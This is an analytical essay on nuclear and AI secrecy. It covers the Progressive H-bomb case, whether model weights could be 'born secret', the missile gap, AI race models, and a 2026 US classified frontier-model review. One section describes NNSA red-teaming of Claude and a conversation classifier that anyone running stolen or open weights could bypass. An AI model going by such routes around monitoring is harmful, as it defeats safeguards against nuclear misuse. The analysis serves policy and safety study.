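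Warren had tried to avoid ruling. The Federation of American Scientists urged an out-of-court settlement, and he offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge to negotiate deletions. The magazine's lawyer answered that its press freedom was not negotiable, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*.

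The injunction lasted less than six months. In August Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers a letter disclosing substantially the same restricted information. Energy Department officials warned each recipient they knew of. On September 15 a judge in California barred a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the department's list of recipients, printed it. The government dropped its suits on September 17, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the magazine's appeal on October 1. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

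No higher court decided whether Warren was right. In a settlement a year later, the government promised not to prosecute, but the magazine had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs, and about 5 percent of the evidence stayed secret. The case also obstructed congressional oversight. When the House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on the classification of private ideas in 1980, officials declined to answer questions because the matter was still pending, and the committee put off its findings on the case. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, testified that the government could not effectively make public material secret again. The collapse of the injunction supports his view, at least for secrets short enough to fit in a letter.

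### Can a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that the Act may already apply to AI. In their simplest case, a model writes correct instructions for building a nuclear weapon. Its developer may then be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the answer from public sources, as Morland did. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. The government then classified his design. Zhang and Henderson expected the risk to rise as models approached the ability of an undergraduate physicist, a level frontier models have since passed.

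Zhang and Henderson go further and claim that if training has put nuclear secrets into a model in a form that users can extract, the weights, or the relevant part of them, might be born secret from that moment. They think this depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter counts as Restricted Data. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot enforce a filter or take the weights back.

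This difference between open and closed models matters for the crime of communicating Restricted Data, but it is a poor guide to what counts as Restricted Data, because Congress defined the category by subject. If an open model's weights are Restricted Data, identical weights on a company's server should be too, even though the company hasn't communicated them. The Act requires background investigations of people who get access to Restricted Data, so officials who took this view would have to clear much of the company's staff or shut the model down. Those consequences are a reason to expect officials to avoid this reading of the Act.

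It would also be hard to say when such a secret was born. A model may reach a design by reasoning at length from individually harmless facts, with a user supplying some of the steps. Zhang and Henderson recognise this difficulty for AI systems that use tools to do research. The argument is stronger when a tester can show that a published model reliably produces one specific secret.

Zhang and Henderson also suggest that prosecutors could use a developer's own risk warnings against it to meet the law's "reason to believe" requirement. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI was substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren seemed to treat the editors' state of mind as settled once he had found the article harmful.

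The editors, however, had much more specific notice, because two officials had told them that this text contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help foreign nations. Warren recorded both conversations in his findings. A forecast about future models doesn't tell a company that a particular answer is secret. Warren was also ruling on a preliminary injunction, for which the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A developer would be in the editors' position if it released a model after government testers had shown it that the model gave away a weapons secret. If general warnings were enough notice, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them.

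Federal power over nuclear information could also weaken state oversight. A 2024 California bill, passed by the legislature but vetoed by the governor, would have made developers liable when their models helped cause mass casualties, including with nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might override parts of such a law, even if federal officials do nothing. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also ask whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. Nuclear policy faced a similar question earlier, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty put its safeguards on materials rather than knowledge.

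### A law to classify AI research

Most AI research has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so even a broad reading of the Atomic Energy Act would not cover it. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a model for a new statute. They think Congress must act because of two recent Supreme Court decisions. In 2022 the Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Both decisions would make it harder for an agency to apply an old law to AI. They would also weaken the case for a broad reading of the Atomic Energy Act, given how long officials themselves disagreed about private data.

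A new statute would still have to pass the constitutional test that Warren applied. Mark and Scher point out that classifying research does not stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers. A law on AI research would therefore be tested when a scientist refused to comply. In 1979 nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even an existential one. The encryption discoveries of December 2026 would give the government a more concrete example of danger, but a defence lawyer would quote the agencies' own statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

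Mark and Scher predict that free-speech law will protect algorithms but not weights, based on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged export rules that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program he had written as academic work. The courts gave some protection to source code, the text that programmers write, but the appeals court did not extend it to object code, the version a computer runs. Mark and Scher treat weights like object code, because engineers do not discuss trillions of parameters one by one. Training algorithms are closer to Bernstein's source code, though a court might protect a company's algorithm less than a professor's.

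Mark and Scher see fewer constitutional obstacles to licensing, under which a developer needs approval before it releases a model. Courts have accepted licensing of speech when the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, the applicant can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. A classified threshold would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards. The Supreme Court has also upheld limits on speech without proof of imminent harm. In 2010, it allowed the government to stop a group from giving legal training to designated terrorist organisations. Because that case did not involve an order to suppress a publication, it supports licensing more than a secrecy law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a revised version of the study, presents the analysis as a starting point for later work.

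### Testing a model for secrets the tester may not see

A company that wants to keep nuclear secrets out of its model's answers generally has staff who don't know the secrets, so they cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Government experts can, but they would reveal the secrets by marking each answer right or wrong, much as the Energy Department did by objecting to Morland's article.

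Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, found a partial solution in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that NNSA experts spent a year attacking Anthropic's Claude models to see what they would reveal. From this work the agency drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Because the list describes conversations, the agency could share it without revealing nuclear secrets.

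Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the developers tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, so they didn't have to use customers' conversations, and that the NNSA checked its results. This let each side keep its confidential material to itself. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests, began using the classifier on Claude conversations, and offered the method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

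Even at that accuracy, most of the conversations the classifier flags could be innocent, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose people hold a million innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, and the classifier judges 96 percent of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous conversations and flag 40,000 innocent ones. The real tool may do much better on innocent users, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* reports that the classifier caught test prompts from Anthropic's own staff without blocking legitimate discussions of nuclear policy or energy. But staff who know what the tool looks for are an easier test than a patient foreign engineer.

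Axios notes that it is also difficult to tell a legitimate researcher from a would-be bomb-maker when both ask the same question. The classifier may miss an approach that the NNSA's experts did not think of, and outsiders can do little to check, because the agency both supplied the signs it looks for and judged the results. The arrangement is voluntary, like the Commission's no-fund contracts, so it does nothing about a developer that chooses not to seek the agency's help.

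A classifier also leaves the model unchanged. It monitors conversations on the company's servers, so a thief who copied the weights, or anyone who downloaded an open model, could run the model without the classifier. For open models, the developer and the NNSA would have to find any problem before release. If they found one, the NNSA would have to decide how much it could tell the company about it.

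## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961, and models of racing under uncertainty

The Americans who built the atomic bomb overestimated a German project they could not see, and General Groves abandoned that estimate only after the Alsos mission had reached the German scientists. In the late 1950s, American officials also overestimated Soviet missile forces, and they could not send a mission to check. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". The CIA has since released both its forecasts and the true numbers, so the error is unusually easy to measure. Scholars have also built mathematical models of races between rivals with varying knowledge of each other, which help explain why a wrong belief about a rival can do more harm than no belief at all.

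### Khrushchev's boasts and the American forecasts

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent faster than any bomber. That autumn the Soviet Union launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputniks I and II. In December a special estimate by the CIA (1957) concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after it fielded its first, and 500 after two or at most three years. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* placed the 500-missile mark between mid-1960 and mid-1962. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) took up the warning, borrowing the word "gap" from a general and placing the gap's most critical years between 1960 and 1964.

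The CIA had estimated what Soviet industry could do but knew little about what it was doing, because Soviet security hid almost all of it, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter), a CIA history released in 2011. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", as quoted in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). In February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and by June a CIA paper accepted this as fact. Secrecy made the boast believable because outsiders could not visit the factories.

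Some evidence pointed the other way. In August 1959 a panel of experts advising Allen Dulles, the CIA director, noticed that the Soviet Union had tested its ICBM only 15 times since the previous November, when the panel had expected 20 to 30 tests. The panel concluded that the programme was deliberate rather than a crash effort. But because the tests continued at all, the intelligence agencies assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. Their estimate of February 1960 forecast the number of launchers, and the Air Force dissented with higher figures for later years. Parkinson and Potter set both beside the true count:

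| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961 the main forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

### Missing evidence

In February 1960 Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, reported that nobody had yet identified an operational Soviet launch site. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so there might have been missiles in the rest. But Inlow worked out from American experience that 500 operational missiles would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. In a dissenting note to the next estimate, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, Army intelligence argued that the lack of such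 signs was itself evidence, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The Air Force assumed that the search had missed the missiles. Georgy Flyorov had reasoned similarly in 1942, when he inferred an American bomb project from the absence of published papers. Flyorov was right and the Air Force was wrong, which suggests that missing evidence proves little by itself. The Air Force also had an interest in the answer, because it ran most of the American missile programme. It had not shared its list of suspected Soviet launch sites with the committee responsible for missile intelligence, and the committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand it formally. Analysts then went through about 95 locations, confirmed only the test range, and called four others possible.

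Congress was in a worse position than the analysts. When Dulles testified to two Senate committees in January 1960, the senators wanted to know why the forecasts had fallen since the year before. The Defense Secretary had just explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build, not what it could build. To senators who could not see the evidence, this looked like a convenient change of method. Although one senator asked him to, Dulles would not separate what he knew about failed Soviet tests from what he didn't know, because the distinction might reveal his sources. Kennedy, meanwhile, said that he wanted to avoid "the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, but the claim that there was a missile gap was weak on exactly those points.

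On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The intelligence estimate that August was the most divided of all, with the CIA director forecasting 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes and observe that they served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

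Within weeks, a new American satellite called Corona returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev cared mostly about the impression it made. By September satellite photographs had shown two ICBM sites under construction and no missiles at many other suspected sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. State Department, 1961) lowered the estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

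The analysts could now see why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and develop a smaller successor. The successor exploded on its launch pad in October 1960 and, according to spies, killed or injured hundreds of people. Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the missile forces had died in an air crash. The September estimate still overstated the current force, but its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the true figure of 91. Photographs of half the likely deployment territory had improved the estimates more than years of argument over Khrushchev's intentions.

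### The build-up and the Gilpatric speech

By 1961 the United States had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this build-up to the overestimate of Soviet missiles, but the overestimate explains why the build-up began better than why it continued after early 1961. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's Deputy Secretary of Defense, recalled in an interview for the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the Pentagon had concluded that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off", meaning that the United States was ahead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara mentioned this to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had warned of the gap.

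Gilpatric made the American lead official in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia, on October 21, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text, and Time published excerpts in *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. He said that after a surprise Soviet attack the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use by striking first. Soviet officials could infer that the United States knew how few missiles they had, despite Khrushchev's claims. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said the speech was partly a message to the Soviet Union about access to Berlin and partly an answer to discussions within NATO.

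In the same speech Gilpatric announced that the government had sped up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and enlarged the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. He justified this by saying that Soviet forces would probably improve. The September estimate did expect the Soviet force to grow quickly once its new missile was ready, but a forecast of about 100 Soviet launchers in 1963 hardly justified 1,000 American missiles in 1965. The American programmes kept the money and supporters they had gained from the inflated forecasts, even after those forecasts were corrected.

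### Did the speech lead to Cuba?

In October 1962, American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that Khrushchev had few missiles that could reach the United States and needed more of them quickly after the American speech that exposed his bluff. He couldn't build ICBMs any faster, but he had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them facing Europe. Some of those missiles could hit American cities if he moved them to Cuba.

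The argument fits the numbers, and Khrushchev's memoirs mention the balance of power as a motive. They also say that he wanted to protect Cuba, which the United States had tried to invade through Cuban exiles in April 1961, six months before Gilpatric spoke. The speech was not the first sign that the bluff had failed. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop revealed in the *Washington Post*, where Soviet officials could have read it a month before Hot Springs, that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50". Khrushchev had always known his own numbers, so the real imbalance would have worried him even if the Americans had kept quiet. The speech probably made his position more urgent, but it is hard to believe that he would have left Cuba alone without it.

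Gilpatric said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he thought the missiles in Cuba were an important tactical step but not a major strategic one. That view was easy for an American official to hold when the United States had an enormous lead. The American disclosure of that lead had relieved Washington and its allies, but it had also made the Soviet Union look weak in public, and a rival in that position may look for a quick way to catch up.

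### A race in which the teams know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects a race to build the first powerful AI. The two-team case is simple enough to work through by hand.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. If a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.5, it scores 0.3. A weaker team with capability 0.6 can beat it by choosing safety 0.2, for a score of 0.4.

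The winner builds its AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither team would gain by changing only its own.

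Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety below s − D, so its payoff from winning is just under s − D at best. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore lets the leader win if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

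A team can therefore be more careful the further ahead it is. When m and e are both 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the leader's average safety is a third and the average risk of disaster is 67 percent.

### A race in which nobody knows

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same s and each has half a chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by m. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains se/m for each unit of safety it gives up. It also loses 1/2 per unit, because the cut makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = m/(2e), or at s = 1 if m/(2e) is more than 1. With m and e both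 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to this situation, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so it is more realistic to assume that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(e + 1), up to 1. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win, while weak teams take more risk. With m and e both 1, the average risk is again 67 percent.

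The tie between the last two cases disappears at other settings. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows | Each knows only itself | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| m = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| m = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is never highest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. Whether it is higher when teams know only their own skill or when they know each other's too depends on the setting. A larger m means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. If each team knows only its own skill, the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak, because a strong team would have won carefully. If each team knows both teams' skill, the winner takes risks whenever the two are close, however strong they are. As m grows, the chance that both teams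 are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so open information becomes more dangerous. With little enmity and a small m, it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own skill.

More competitors raise the risk in most settings. With five teams and m and e both equal to 1, the risk is 80 percent if no team knows anything and 83 percent in the other two cases.

### Not knowing a rival's strength and overestimating it

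In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range of possible values and how likely each one is. The model therefore doesn't cover mistaken beliefs like those of American officials in 1960, whose estimate of Soviet missile strength was wrong.

The formula s = D/e shows the effect of such a mistake. If m and e are both 1, a leader that knows its true lead is 0.5 chooses safety 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. The risk is the same if nobody knows anything, because both teams then choose 0.5. But if the leader believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses safety 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. It gave up safety to win by a margin of at least 0.4 that it did not need.

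American officials went further and thought they were behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's level of precaution in this kind of race as (1 − e)D/e, which is zero when e = 1. In a race that bitter, a leader that mistakenly thought it was behind would drop all its precautions.

A leader can also overestimate its lead. Suppose its true lead is 0.1, but it thinks the lead is 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. A laggard that knows the truth can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The leader then loses, though the risk of disaster is about 60 percent, lower than the 90 percent it would have been if the leader had known its true lead. Without good information, overestimating a rival and underestimating it are equally easy. But officials will be blamed for losing and rarely for risking a disaster that didn't happen, so they have reason to overestimate the rival.

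### When the better team can still lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck. They use "decisiveness" (λ) to mean how strongly the scores determine the winner. The leading team wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. With λ = 1, a team ahead by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time. With λ = 10, it wins 73 percent of the time. As λ grows further, its chance of winning approaches 100 percent, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

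Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small cut in safety then gives a large advantage. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. When rivals learn each other's strength, some find they are far apart and relax, while others find they are close and cut corners. At low decisiveness the first effect is larger, so public information is safer than private information. At high decisiveness the second can be larger. In one high-enmity setting from Emery-Xu and colleagues, private information becomes safer at λ = 6, where a side that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. The difference isn't always large. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe the extreme case, put the risk at about 49 percent for both kinds of information at that same setting.

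Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to support the model. After the Soviet Union openly showed its strength with Sputnik, the United States rushed to launch its own satellite and did so four months later. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, kept its weapons secret and set off no race. They attribute the missile gap to private information. In their account, the United States gambled because it believed it was weak, and it might not have done so if Moscow had credibly shown its capabilities.

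The missile gap fits this account only loosely. The United States built many more missiles rather than building carelessly to finish first, and Emery-Xu and colleagues separate that kind of competition from races for a new technology. Their private-information case also assumes that each side has the odds right, but American forecasters had them badly wrong. Credible news of Soviet weakness arrived in 1961 but did not stop the build-up.

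### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming that all teams have the same enmity towards one another, that only the winner's safety matters, and that teams go straight to equilibrium instead of reacting over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the second assumption by letting the loser's tests cause disasters too. This raises the risk, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Their version seems closer to AI, where companies in second and third place also release models.

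Both models fix each side's capability at the start, so neither side can catch up, as Khrushchev tried to do by putting missiles in Cuba. Neither side can leave the race either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), two states can leave, and the paper examines how harmful uncontrolled AI would have to be for pausing to be in their interest. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

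The teams in both models can't bluff, spy, sabotage each other or decide what to publish, all of which governments did between 1957 and 1961. The models also leave out domestic actors such as an Air Force with its own forecast or a senator running for president. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy makes trust and agreement between teams harder, but their formulas omit this. The finding that ignorance is safest is therefore a weak reason to classify anything. A government can hide its own strength, but it can't make its rival ignorant in the harmless way the model describes, because the rival will guess and may be wrong.

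Estimating a rival's strength may be harder with AI than it was with missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as one counts planes or missiles, and that the available measures of capability are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to AI far beyond human ability, although American politicians often speak as if it were. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress, and recommends that intelligence agencies track things they can measure, such as data centres' electricity use. Electricity use is less informative than a photograph of a launch pad, though, because it shows how much computing a rival does but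 not what that computing has achieved.

Companies add a further delay because they may keep their best models internal for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down together but see each other's progress only once it reaches the market. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before the others can respond, which makes cheating more tempting.

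## The US review of frontier models, with its classified benchmark and unpublished rules

A government can avoid some of the guesswork behind the missile gap by testing the AI models that its own companies build. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department's standards institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In June 2026 the administration went further and ordered a review built around a classified test. It was responding to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human direction, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. The administration has not published the test or the rules that go with it.

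### What the order set up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a test and a set of rules, with help from White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

The test is a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, a term the order doesn't define. Under the White House text, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to choosing the threshold or to judging a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, which would mean the director sets the threshold and decides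 which models meet it.

The rules, which the order calls a framework, apply only to developers who choose to take part. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. If a company finishes a model on March 1 and gives the government the full 30 days, the partners get it on March 31. The order doesn't limit how long they may have it to themselves, so a company that wants to sell to everyone could wait much longer than a month.

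The clause at the end of Section 3 against compulsory licensing, preclearance and permits applies only to that section and doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic suspend two models. Later that month OpenAI agreed to limit forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing over the review, says in its court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), that OpenAI did so at the government's request and without any public order. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thought the companies had probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The review is legally voluntary, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its main products may not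 feel free to refuse.

A developer that disagrees with the NSA director has little recourse, because the order provides no appeal and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### What is classified and what is only withheld

The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the framework or the list of trusted partners, but as of August officials were declining to publish them.

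Reporters have learned part of the framework from people who attended White House briefings. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that are state of the art and present a national security risk. Officials had not clearly defined either condition, according to a person familiar with one briefing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). They asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model, which stays in a high-security environment that logs every use. During the review, the company's own employees face limits on using the model.

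The framework leaves out open models. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could hardly have covered Chinese developers, but it could have covered American companies that publish their weights.

### GOLD EAGLE

The same order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, working with other agencies and volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse is meant to stop participants from duplicating or disrupting one another's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to patch first. Models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them. In May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had asked Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to plan for more reports than existing public and private processes could handle.

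The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on July 14 without saying which companies had joined, on what terms, or under what legal authority. In August, *AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, described the terms as still unsettled and said industry had an early chance to shape them.

The government has few stronger cases for secrecy than a list of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could exploit any of them. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding such data could become targets. The terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE are much less sensitive, and Congress had reason to want them because it was debating the law the effort relies on. That law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share information about threats from liability and disclosure. It was due to expire on September 30, and a senior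 official had said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Members of Congress did not know how the government's most ambitious use of the law worked, and the Treasury had not specifically asked them for money to run GOLD EAGLE.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete. Asked about publishing it, an official told Axios that just because things were unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), companies outside the process would get no details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Officials also told the companies they would hold a public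 event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed requests with four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the companies involved in each, and the legal authority for both. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. None of the four agencies had produced a record by September 1, when Protect Democracy sued and asked a federal court in Washington to order disclosure by the end of the month. It argued that winning later would be too late, because new models were already going through the review under unpublished rules.

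The White House science office made the first release, 132 pages, within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the fact that two of the president's technology advisers had joined the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority.

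On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and it withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents:

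| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Under the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal government deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president.

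### Do the exemptions fit?

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the August remark. The framework is dated July 31, and three days later an official defended the decision not to publish it on the grounds that it was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or only parts of the document may be secret, although according to the October letter officials could not release any part separately. Someone may also have classified it after the remark. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document even after a member of the public has requested it, but only if a senior official directs it document by document.

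If the framework was already classified on August 4, anyone at the companies who saw the secret parts that day needed a clearance. Protect Democracy had cited the disclosure to companies as a sign that the document was unclassified. The October letter describes the expected harm from disclosure as "grave damage", which matches neither the standard for Secret information ("serious damage") nor the one for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage").

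Exemption 5 exists to protect drafts and legal advice, so it suits the draft order. It is a weak basis for withholding the framework, which officials had finished, presented to outside companies and begun to apply. The government can reply that voluntary rules are not binding, and that a separate privilege covers papers written for the president.

For Exemption 3, the letter cites the 2015 Act behind GOLD EAGLE. That law protects threat information that companies share, so it is a poor fit for rules that officials wrote themselves. The claim is slightly stronger for the trusted partners, because officials derived those names from customer lists that AI companies had submitted. Exemption 4 fits these records best, as customer lists are a familiar kind of business secret. Even so, officials could have blacked out the names and released the rest of each email.

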